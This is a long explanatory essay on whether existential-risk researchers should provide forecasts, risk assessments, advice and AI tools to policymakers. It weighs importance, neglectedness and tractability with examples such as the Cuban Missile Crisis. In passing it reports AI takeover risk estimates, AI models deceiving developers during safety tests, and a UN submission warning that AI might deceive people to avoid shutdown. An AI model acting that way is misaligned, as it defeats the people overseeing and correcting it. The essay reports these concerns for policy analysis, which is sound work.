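# Should existential-risk researchers work on decision support for policymakers?

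## What is decision support for policymakers, and why would existential-risk researchers do it?

Decision support is help with a decision that someone else makes. It may be a forecast, an analysis, an exercise, advice or software, and most of it is unrelated to catastrophe. The Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia counts decision trees, simulations and expert systems among the field's techniques. *Decision-support systems for natural-hazards and land-management issues* (Dinitz, Forney and Byrd, 2012), from the US Geological Survey, describes interactive tools that use data and models to help planners and policymakers prepare for long-term hazards. A policymaker is an elected leader, official or adviser who makes government decisions or directly shapes them.

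Since about 2017, some existential-risk researchers have argued that they should also work on decision support. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines it similarly. Existential-risk researchers try to understand or reduce such risks, and they include AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing great harm. They are interested in government because, as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Improving decision making in key institutions*, governments control vast resources and are sometimes the only actors able to work on a global problem. One bad government decision in a crisis could also undo a good deal of careful technical work.

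The organisation's usual example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017), US intelligence agencies judged it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers treated this as nearly certain. The phrase could have meant 70% or 80%, and nobody involved thought hard about what would follow if the estimate was wrong. On this account, a numerical probability might have helped. But the same page also reports a rival account, in which the US government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped the intelligence. If so, a better-calibrated estimate would have changed little.

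### Decision support and advocacy

Advocacy is trying to get a policymaker to adopt a particular view or policy. Suppose a minister has three options for the most capable AI models: a licence before release, a duty to report serious incidents, or a rule that makes developers pay for damage. A group doing decision support might forecast, for each option, the probability that a dangerous model reaches the public within three years, the cost to developers, and the chance that companies move abroad. A minister who worries most about catastrophe and one who worries most about investment could both use that forecast and still choose different options. A group doing advocacy has already settled on the licence. It spends its time holding meetings, drafting clauses and recruiting allies, and if it cites the forecast, it will cite the parts that favour licensing.

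Pannell Discussions, a blog on research and policy, summarises a finer set of distinctions by the political scientist Roger Pielke. A "pure scientist" makes information available and takes no interest in its use. A "science arbiter" answers policymakers' factual questions, an "issue advocate" argues for one option, and an "honest broker" lays out the range of options and leaves the choice to others. Arbiters and brokers both do decision support. The broker's defining mark is an effort "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", as Pielke puts it in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*.

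Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, concedes that a single person will find it very difficult to be a broker in a highly political setting, because experts disagree about what the science shows, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science, goes further and argues that all analysis serves some constituency. The minister's forecast partly supports this, since someone had to choose the three policies and decide to give a dangerous release its own column. A workable test is whether a policymaker with quite different priorities could still use the product, which is true of the forecast but not of the campaign.

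### Five forms of support

Forecasts have the best-developed research behind them. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament that was won by a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock and his collaborators studied "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The best of them combined many kinds of information into one overall guess, and the pooled guesses of several superforecasters tended to beat the best individual. However, 80,000 Hours notes that most of the progress concerns well-defined questions about the near future. Many questions about existential risk are complex and look more than a few years ahead, and 80,000 Hours considers it unproven that anyone can reliably do much better than chance on questions like these.

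A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 risks twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The experts expected the measures to reduce the severity of harm, but still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for several, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. Comparing the two judgements is useful to officials because the difference is an estimate of how much the measures would help.

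In a scenario exercise, participants make decisions as an invented crisis unfolds. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held an exercise called Event 201 in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. Leaders from business, government and public health responded to a fictional coronavirus pandemic. Such exercises are useful more for exposing gaps in plans while there is time to fix them than for predicting events.

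Expert advice is the most familiar form of decision support. LawAI (2026), the Institute for Law & AI, lists consulting for governments, academia and industry as one of its core activities, alongside legal research and fellowships. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* justifies this kind of work on the grounds that decision-makers often lack a full picture of their options and the trade-offs between them, and that government bodies are short of expertise. GovAI supplies such expertise, so it has an interest in making this argument.

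AI decision tools are AI systems that help with a decision by forecasting, analysing, checking or advising. In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) imagined systems that forecast geopolitical events better than any human, suggest considerations that might be crucial to a leader's decision, and point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking. At the time, their own work had reached the stage of benchmarks (standard tests) for geopolitical forecasting.

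Each of the five forms helps with only some parts of a decision. *Improving Institutional Decision-Making* (Moss, Green and Clayton 2020) divides a decision into six parts: framing the decision, defining goals and values, generating options, gathering information, reasoning soundly, and committing to action. Forecasts and risk assessments mostly supply information. Advice can add options, and an exercise can show that officials have framed the problem badly. It is much harder for an outsider to get officials to commit to action, and without that commitment the other five parts achieve nothing.

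### Value-neutral and value-oriented support

Supporters of the idea disagree most about goals and values. *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka V, 2021), an essay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates two kinds of work that are often given the same name. Value-neutral support makes an institution better at reaching whatever goals it has, for example through a forecasting method that any ministry, company or army can use. Value-oriented support aims to turn decisions towards particular goals, such as lower existential risk. A group can do this by helping only institutions whose aims are already good, or by trying to change an institution's aims.

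The essay's argument rests on a rough formula:

benefit of an institution = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment is how far an institution's aims serve general wellbeing, and it can be negative. Decision quality is how well the institution pursues those aims. Suppose two ministries have alignment scores of +1 and −1, and both have a decision quality of 2. A new tool raises the decision quality of both to 3. The first ministry then does one more unit of good and the second does one more unit of harm, so the net effect is zero. If the second ministry is also more powerful, which counts under "other factors", the net effect is harmful.

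This is why Lizka V finds the route to impact clearer for value-oriented work. The case for a value-neutral tool also requires a reason to think that the institutions adopting it have good aims on the whole. Value-oriented work addresses this directly, by choosing the institution or working on its aims. Lizka V considers several possible reasons for neutral tools. One is that most institutions are benign, since they exist to benefit someone and rarely set out to hurt anybody. Lizka V finds this plausible but points out that a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the rest. Another is that better reasoning might improve an institution's aims, but Lizka V finds no clear argument that it would. A third is that well-meaning institutions might adopt new tools first. Lizka V doubts this, knowing of efficient institutions that do great harm and well-meaning ones that are slow to change. A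 fair reply to this last doubt is that tools spread through professional networks, so a tool that anyone may use can still reach mostly people its makers know.

Lizka V wrote as a visiting fellow and disclaimed any serious experience in the field, but the argument requires little experience because it depends on the sign of a product. Value-oriented work also has problems of its own. An institution's aims may be very hard to change, and trying to change them is close to advocacy, whereas technical help for a well-chosen institution need not be.

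### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Supporters of the idea usually defend it with three measures that they also apply to malaria or nuclear war. Importance is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Neglectedness is how few people and resources already go to it. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the names scale and solvability for importance and tractability, and defines the three so that they multiply:

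good done / extra unit of resources = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit of resources)

The terms on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. A unit of resources can be a dollar or a year of someone's work.

To use invented numbers, suppose that completely solving the problem of bad government decisions would cut existential risk by one percentage point, that 100 people work on the problem, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. One more person is a 1% increase in resources. If progress is proportional to resources, that person solves 0.01% of the problem and lowers existential risk by one in a million. If 1,000 people were already working on it, and doubling their number would still solve 1%, one more person would lower the risk by one in ten million.

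*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, objects that the formula's middle quantities cancel, leaving only "good done per extra person or dollar". They do cancel, but the formula includes them because the pieces are easier to estimate than the whole. The essay also objects that some problems yield little or no good until the last piece is in place, which is a more serious concern for decision support. For such problems, the value of solving the next share is misleading because it is close to nothing until the final share and then enormous, so the essay would use the average value per share instead. Decision support can be like this, since an excellent forecast does no good if it reaches a minister a week after the vote. 80,000 Hours itself warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and "better government decisions" is a very broad problem.

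### How the idea developed

The discussion among existential-risk researchers goes back largely to *Improving institutional decision-making*, a profile that Jess Whittlestone wrote for 80,000 Hours (Whittlestone, 2017). It started from the observation that present institutions look much like those that failed in the two world wars, while the worst cases they must now prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. The 2017 version placed the subject among the most pressing problems to work on. The profile has since become more guarded. It now calls the problem "moderately tractable", reports that people disagree a lot about what to do, and expresses some scepticism that the issue is as pressing as better-defined ones such as AI safety and nuclear risk.

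In December 2020 Moss, Green and Clayton announced a volunteer working group to find out which institutions matter most and which methods improve their decisions. Their working definition of the subject covered both the technical quality of decisions and their alignment with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. When the group surveyed the movement's members, 43 people commented on the definition. Lizka V reports that a large majority disliked the phrase about alignment, most often because it might put outsiders off.

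The group became the Effective Institutions Project, which by July 2022 had received just over $45,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Effective Institutions Project*. It has since moved towards particular risks. It now lists existential risk reduction in its self-description, and one of its staff manages a fund for work on AI risk.

AI safety researchers came to the idea differently. Dan Hendrycks included "informed decision making" in an earlier paper on machine learning safety, and explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the aim was to avoid decisions based on unreliable gut reactions during a crisis. The 2022 list by Woodside and Hendrycks has a separate entry for using machine learning to improve political leaders' decisions, and gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as the example of what might go wrong.

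| Measure | Score | Reason given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2 | Could help with the development and deployment of AI, but would solve no fundamental problem in AI safety on its own |
| Neglectedness | 3 | Few people cared about superforecasting, and fewer about machine learning for it |
| Tractability | 2 | An application of machine learning, but fairly far outside the abilities of the models of the time |

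Hendrycks and Mazeika printed the same scores that June and called them rough estimates that would probably change. Most of the twelve research areas in their table got full marks for importance, but improving leaders' decisions did not, so even sympathetic researchers ranked this work a little below the core of their field. The scores reflect opinion in 2022. The reason given for the tractability score is based on models from before the release of ChatGPT, so it is little guide to what AI systems can do for a leader today.

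Woodside and Hendrycks also called the whole area tentative. Better forecasting might require more capable AI in general, which could speed up the danger they hoped to reduce. They also cited the writer Nassim Taleb's complaint that relying on forecasts creates a false sense of security. The three scores don't cover either worry, or whether existential-risk researchers are well placed to help governments decide and could do harm by trying.

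## How much could better government decisions reduce existential risk?

A forecast lowers existential risk only if someone acts differently because of it. Suppose a research group estimates a 10% chance that a new AI model will help an amateur build a biological weapon, while the minister responsible assumes the chance is close to zero. Several steps must succeed before the estimate makes anyone safer. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and each assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

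| Link | What must hold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and new | The estimate is roughly right, and the minister would not have learned it anyway | 50% |
| In time | Someone who can act sees it before the decision | 20% |
| Decision | The minister believes it, and it outweighs the reasons for carrying on as before | 10% |
| Execution | Officials enforce the new decision and companies comply | 50% |

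Multiplying the four gives 0.5%. If the new decision would cut existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the average reduction is one in 200,000. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 40,000 lives, which is why supporters can accept a low chance of success. On these numbers, perfecting the analysis would at most double the benefit, whereas always getting it to the minister in time would multiply the benefit by five. This assumes that the new decision is an improvement. If it made matters worse, getting the analysis to the minister in time more often would increase the harm.

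### Unforced errors

The size of the possible benefit depends on why people run these risks. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden attributes most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, to "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people do not want a takeover, but Finnveden thinks many of them underestimate the danger and so allow things they would otherwise stop. His own probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected them to have well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. He says much the same of human extinction in general, and strongly suspects that the majority who don't want it could stop the few who might cause it.

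Some evidence suggests that powerful people have not thought much about the danger. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "takeover" in one and "superintelligence" in 15, although about 7% raised some concern about losing control of AI. The search is weak evidence about ministers, since the submissions came from outside organisations. The author, whose group does advocacy and wants more people to do it, based the estimate about policymakers largely on personal meetings. The author also concedes that some officials have had the conversation and dismissed the risk.

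Finnveden's "more than halve" refers to the effect of powerful people in general coming to see the risk accurately, which no single project will achieve. Suppose someone estimates the risk of takeover at 30%, but would put it at 15% if leaders were well calibrated. By that estimate, a project that closed 1% of the gap in leaders' understanding would lower the risk by 0.15 percentage points, provided that risk falls steadily as understanding improves. It may not fall steadily, because informing individual ministers in a sceptical cabinet might change nothing until they form a majority, and then change a great deal.

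### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Woodside and Hendrycks think the world has come closest to global catastrophe in fast-moving crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) describes what weapons each side had and what the Americans knew about them.

On 16 October President Kennedy saw spy-plane photographs, taken two days earlier, of Soviet medium-range missile bases in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey.

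Kennedy's advisers had good pictures of the missile sites but were wrong about much else. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not believe that the nuclear warheads had arrived, but a cargo ship had unloaded 90 on 4 October, including 36 for the medium-range missiles, and another 68 arrived on 23 October. According to Christopher Klein, writing for the History channel, the CIA estimated on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. US intelligence also missed nuclear torpedoes, according to Heitchue (2022) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

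The most dangerous gap in US knowledge concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* records that US analysts spotted launchers for such weapons on 25 October, but that US policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been in Cuba too. Nearly 100 tactical weapons were on the island, some 15 miles from the US base at Guantanamo. On 27 October, hours before the settlement, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed forces) proposed air strikes and an invasion. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy a few days later that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. Even if nobody did, military planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days.

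Norris thinks Soviet use of these weapons against an invading force was one of the likelier ways a nuclear war could have started. Knowing about the warheads would therefore have undermined the assumption behind the invasion plan. Even an adviser who didn't know about them could have helped. If the adviser had guessed that there was a 30% chance of tactical warheads in Cuba, and a one in three chance that Soviet troops would fire them at a landing force, he could have told Kennedy that invading meant a 10% chance of nuclear war. These figures are also invented, but an adviser could have made this kind of estimate in 1962.

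Policymakers sometimes lacked careful reasoning more than they lacked facts. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, advised destroying the Soviet missiles in Cuba. When others asked what would happen next, he predicted that the Soviets would destroy American missiles in Turkey and that the United States would then have to strike a base inside the Soviet Union. After that, he said, "we hope" that "cooler heads will prevail".

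However, Kennedy did not invade. According to the National Security Archive, he was not interested in discussing the plan with Taylor on 27 October because he was trying to work out a settlement. Better information would probably not have changed the outcome, and would have mattered most if Khrushchev had held out longer. It might not have had a calming effect either. Norris thinks that confirmation of the tactical warheads could have complicated the outcome. An outside researcher could not have discovered a secret that American spy planes had missed. At best, an outsider could have questioned the planners' assumptions, and would have needed access to them within days.

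A nuclear war in 1962 would have been an immense catastrophe, but it also may not have been an existential one. The Cuban Missile Crisis is stronger evidence that leaders take enormous risks without key facts than that decision support would have lowered existential risk by any particular amount.

### What Greenblatt's estimates measure

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports numerical estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, of how much the world's level of effort matters. He compares plans that involve different levels of effort. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each AI company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development.

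Greenblatt first estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A estimate to about 19%, because reaching 7% would take a nearly ideal version of the plan. By his revised estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 26 percentage points (58%) instead of 38 (84%).

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the same project, describes the extra time as a cautious decade spent solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

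These figures are one person's judgements and are not based on an experiment or a track record of similar events. Plans A and D differ in political will, meaning how hard governments and companies try, and the estimates don't show how much of that difference comes from officials' ignorance. Decision support can deliver some of the 26-point reduction only by making something like Plan A more likely. If it raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point in a world otherwise headed for Plan D, it would lower the risk by about a quarter of a point. That would be a very good result for a small field, but nobody has shown that forecasts or advice can produce it.

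On Greenblatt's account, even a strong agreement would leave a large risk of 19%. This is consistent with Woodside and Hendrycks, who concede that better judgement would not solve any fundamental safety problem on its own. A government can give researchers more time and make companies use their results, but the researchers still have to find methods that work.

### Mistakes and conflicting interests

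The main objection to Finnveden's argument is that governments and companies often understand a danger well enough but carry on because they benefit from it. This view fits conflict theory, which holds that bad outcomes happen because people want different things and the powerful get their way. The alternative, mistake theory, holds that bad outcomes happen because people get facts or reasoning wrong.

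Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, debated the point with a critic who had lost faith in explaining things to decision-makers. The critic argued that companies would refuse even a complete solution to AI's ethical problems, because the market rewards something else. In the critic's view, a company head worried enough to slow down would face pressure from investors, lose the job, or lose to a competitor. The critic added that many leaders and early employees of today's AI companies started out very concerned about safety. Another participant replied that loss of control is a special case, because company heads would gladly accept a solution to it when a takeover would kill or sideline them too.

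Wei Dai was unsure which theory is right and thought the truth might be a mixture. Some decision-makers may be nearly impossible to convince, but others, such as people building AI advisers, may be more open. He also admitted that he had few of the skills or connections that would be useful if conflict theory were true. Most researchers are probably in the same position, so they have reason to be suspicious when they find mistake theory convincing.

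A simple model of a race between two countries shows how beliefs and interests combine. Suppose that each country values winning the race at 100, losing it at 40, an agreed slowdown at 80 and an AI takeover at 0. If either country races, there is a probability *p* of takeover. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
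|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 80 | 40 × (1 − *p*) |
| **Race** | 100 × (1 − *p*) | 70 × (1 − *p*) |

If the rival races, racing is always better. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 100 × (1 − *p*) is more than 80, so when *p* is below 20%. If both governments think the risk is 5%, each will therefore race whatever the other does, although both would prefer the agreed slowdown. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both think the risk is 30%, each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so, which makes the game a stag hunt. Here a better estimate of the risk can make a deal possible. The values in the table put the threshold at 20% to match Finnveden, who is fairly optimistic that countries would stop an international race if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more.

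A government's interests affect the other numbers. A government that valued the agreed slowdown at only 50, perhaps because it wanted to dominate its rival, would hold back only if it thought the risk was above 50%, so an accurate forecast of 30% would not change its decision.

Convincing one government is not enough either. If the other still believes the risk is 5%, it will race, and the convinced government then does better by racing too. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) warns that if some groups listen to cautious AI advisers while others race ahead, a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. One commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario says that two governments need much less conviction to make a deal than to each refuse to build superintelligence while knowing that the other could build it in secret.

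The objection applies more to companies than to governments, because a company that slows down alone loses business, while a government can slow all its companies at once. Finnveden expects that a state that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop the race inside its borders, and Wei Dai thinks solving the problem means overriding markets through regulation and international agreements. On both views, information could still affect a government's decisions, though less so where the government fears a foreign rival.

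Mistakes and interests also reinforce each other. Finnveden points out that people often prefer one belief to another, and that unclear evidence lets them hold the one they prefer while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. Clearer evidence makes this harder. But another commenter on the scenario doubts that new findings will help, because people who have already considered the issue and remain unworried have failed to respond to the evidence they had.

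### When information is the missing piece

A lack of information is most likely to be the obstacle when a decision-maker already wants to avoid the disaster, can act without the consent of people who would lose from the action, and lacks a fact that would change which option looks best. Kennedy's choice about invading Cuba fits these conditions well. He badly wanted to avoid nuclear war, he could refuse the Joint Chiefs, and the warheads were directly relevant to how much harm an invasion would do.

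In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check the orders for sequences that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls screening a reasonable and fairly cheap measure that people have long advocated. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not mandatory when the essay appeared. Officials who put screening in their plan already know about the danger, so another forecast of an engineered pandemic would probably do less to advance it than a draft rule with cost estimates. Even then, someone with the power and will to pass the rule would have to act.

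## Is the work neglected?

Whether decision support looks neglected or crowded depends on whether government analysts are counted. About 500 people worldwide worked on the policy side of AI safety in 2025, while the British government alone has 17,000 analysts.

### The specialists

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted 49 organisations and the equivalent of 500 full-time workers in non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. His table lists only 45 organisations and 489 full-time equivalents, so the totals are approximate. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed what share of each one's staff worked on AI safety.

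Readers thought the count was too high in some places and too low in others. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing. LawAI, for example, is not in the table. The total also includes 85 people at three government bodies, who both give advice and receive it from outside. McAleese estimated growth at about 30% a year, which would take the total to around 700 by the end of 2026.

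Many of these people don't work on decision support, because the table also covers a grant-maker, several campaign groups and a project for whistleblowers. Even fewer people work on AI decision tools. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, 80,000 Hours says it knows of only a handful of projects that build them.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports about 3.6 governance researchers per advocate in the United States. The figure comes from an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, who went through public websites and LinkedIn pages in 2025 and sorted people by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He split managers and support staff between the two groups, for totals of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates.

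He left out the ten people at his own organisation, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He estimated that allowing for researchers who also do some advocacy would bring it a little below three. He wanted more people to become advocates, and he kept his list of names private, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people. The ratio has no category for decision support. A policy analyst who briefs a ministry every week counts as a researcher, although she may have more contact with officials than some of the advocates do.

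### The ordinary supply

Governments already pay for far more decision support than these specialists could provide. *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports a request of $81.9 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* adds $50.0 billion. If each of McAleese's 500 people cost $200,000 a year, the whole field would cost $100 million, less than a thousandth of the combined request. The comparison is rough because the breakdown is secret and much of the money presumably pays for collecting information, for example with satellites.

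In Britain, the Government Analysis Function has members in every department, including economists, statisticians and social researchers. Its *About the Analysis Function* describes their mission as helping the government "to make better decisions". Ministers also have their own political advisers. *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer* (Dunton, 2026) reports that there were 159 on 31 March 2026, up from 130 a year earlier. Think tanks, consultancies and AI companies that sell to governments also provide decision support.

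An existential-risk researcher who offers officials a general course in forecasting competes with all of these people. Far fewer people can explain how an AI model might deceive its developers during safety tests and what a regulator could do about it.

Even this shortage could end quickly if governments decide to hire. The UK AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and already has 75 people across McAleese's lists of technical and non-technical staff, more than any other organisation. Outside specialists are therefore likely to matter most before a government takes the risk seriously.

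### What people told the United Nations

Another measure of neglect is how often a subject comes up in policy debates. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions received before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The search covered more terms than the two already mentioned.

| Term or topic | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
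| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

A search for exact words misses submissions that describe the danger differently. The earlier figure of about 7% comes from a commenter who used the AI model Claude to check every submission for loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar. Claude flagged 108 submissions. The African Union, for example, warned that AI systems might deceive people to avoid being shut down. South Korea's AI safety institute warned that regulation might come too late beyond a certain level of capability.

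The essay's author replied that losing control of an AI system is not the same as an existential catastrophe. He used another version of Claude to read the 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had tagged as being about AI that pursues its own goals. About nine of them, or 0.6% of all submissions, discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The two results are compatible, though both depend on an AI model's reading of the texts.

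The low numbers partly reflect who made submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group (Aneja and Gupta, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Many contributors cared about safety in a broader sense. According to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, most groups other than governments ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity-building first.

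An organisation that wrote plainly about extinction would have been one of about ten to do so, and the essay recommends such submissions as a way to contribute with few resources. Even a rare submission can have little effect, though. Aneja and Gupta point out that the Dialogue has no authority to turn the input it receives into enforceable commitments, and that the United States largely stayed away.

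### When a small field is a good sign

Small fields attract people who want to do good, because work on a problem has diminishing returns. The first people to arrive usually take the best opportunities and leave harder or less useful ones for later arrivals. If each doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good, a person who joins a field of 500 achieves 34 times as much as one who joins a field of 17,000.

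CeSIA's experience fits this pattern. People often told its head that other groups already "covered" an institution, and he sometimes found that this meant one person had given one talk there in 2023. As far as he knows, CeSIA was the first organisation to give a private presentation on loss of control at three major international institutions.

But returns may rise before they fall. Suppose an official acts only after hearing the same warning from three independent advisers, and each adviser who tries has a 20% chance of being heard.

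| Advisers who try | Chance that the official acts | Gain from the last five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 6 points |
| 10 | 32% | 26 points |
| 15 | 60% | 28 points |
| 20 | 79% | 19 points |
| 25 | 90% | 11 points |

In this model the first five advisers achieve much less than the next five, so joining an almost empty field is worthwhile mainly if others will follow. As some evidence that repetition matters, the essay cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. The study was of the public, and officials may respond differently. Still, the author concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that funders should stop treating a second group with the same message as redundant.

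Competition for policymakers' attention also weakens the argument that the work is neglected because few people do it. The essay estimates that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks, and that probably not many more in Brussels discuss them candidly. By contrast, 890 lobbyists worked on the EU's digital laws in 2025, and industry gets most of the European Commission's senior meetings on AI.

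If a group's influence equals its share of everyone competing for attention, adding a sixth person to a group of five facing 890 lobbyists would raise that share by 0.11 percentage points. Adding one person to a group of 50 would raise it by 0.10 points, so under this assumption the field's small size barely increases a newcomer's influence. The real contest is less one-sided, since those lobbyists work on many laws and don't all oppose AI safety rules.

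A large field doesn't always succeed in changing policy, either. The essay compares AI governance with climate policy, where 3,907 non-governmental organisations have observer status at the UN, although its author admits that the comparison is loose. 80,000 Hours cites climate change as an example of institutions ignoring scientists for decades.

A field can also be small because people tried the work and gave up, or had good reason to expect it to fail. When a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong urged AI safety researchers to spend more effort on buying time, many readers replied that people would do the outreach badly and that bad outreach backfires. The essay's author thinks this objection was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time. He also doesn't know why funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, whose strategy looked sound to him, and says they may have had good reasons.

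The shortage of AI decision tools is less discouraging, because few people had tried to build them before the technology was ready. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) observe in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that speeding up particular AI applications would have seemed a stretch five years earlier. The shortage is therefore weak evidence about whether the work would succeed. People have been briefing officials for much longer, so a shortage of briefings is more likely to mean that the work is difficult.

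### Will companies build the tools anyway?

AI companies can make money from systems that reason and forecast well, so they may build good decision tools without help from existential-risk researchers. If so, a researcher who builds a tool first only makes it available sooner. Suppose governments' use of the tool would lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points a year during a dangerous period. Having it six months sooner would lower the risk by 0.005 points, while having it two weeks sooner would lower it by about 0.0004 points.

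80,000 Hours accepts that commercial interest usually reduces counterfactual impact, but argues that a small head start could still matter a great deal. If verification tools arrived a few months earlier, companies or governments might be able to settle a safety agreement before anyone builds a dangerous system. An early project might also attract investment and produce knowledge that helps later tools arrive sooner. If the work is left to the market, good tools might arrive only after the most important decisions have been made.

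80,000 Hours cites mRNA vaccines as an example of delay, since researchers had proved the technology by the mid-2000s but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example also shows how fast companies can move once customers appear, because they delivered the vaccines within a year of the pandemic creating a market. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly expect that the possible head start may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, but could be many months or even years for less profitable or less fashionable ones.

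This makes the choice of tool important. Traders will pay for forecasts of markets, but 80,000 Hours sees much less commercial pressure to forecast other things or to help people reason about ethics. A system for verifying an AI treaty has few customers until governments want a treaty. Buyers also cannot easily tell good forecasts of rare catastrophes from bad ones, so a company can sell such forecasts without making them accurate. A researcher who tests them could help even if many products are already on the market.

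### How many people should do it?

Three recommendations suggest that very different numbers of people should move into this kind of work. The headcounts below are based on McAleese's total of 1,100 people in AI safety, which includes technical researchers, and on the US count of researchers and advocates.

| Source | Recommendation | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | About 30% of the existential-risk field should focus on useful AI applications now, and perhaps more than half later | 330 |
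| 80,000 Hours | A few hundred more people should work on AI decision tools | A few hundred |
| *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* | The US should have between one and three advocates for every governance researcher | 73 to 138 researchers would switch |

80,000 Hours says it is less optimistic than Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt about sending many more people into the area, but its number is about as large and covers a narrower kind of work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, include AI systems that automate safety research, protect information or detect dangerous pathogens, so decision support would get only part of their 30%. However, 30% of everyone working on existential risk would be more than 330 people, because the field also includes those who work on pandemics and nuclear war.

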